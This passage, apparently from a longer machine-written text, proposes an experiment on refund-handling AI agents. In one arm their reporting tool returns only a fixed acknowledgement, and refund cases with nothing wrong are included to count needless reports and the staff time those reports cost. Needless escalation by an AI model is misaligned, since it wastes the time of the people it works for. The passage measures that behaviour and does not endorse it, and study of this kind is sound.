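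A third group of agents could have a reporting tool that sends back only a fixed acknowledgement and puts the case on hold. If these agents request as few wrong refunds as those whose reports get a real answer, the benefit comes from being able to report a case, not from what people say in reply. The cases should also include many refunds with nothing wrong, so the company can count the needless reports and the minutes employees spend reading them.
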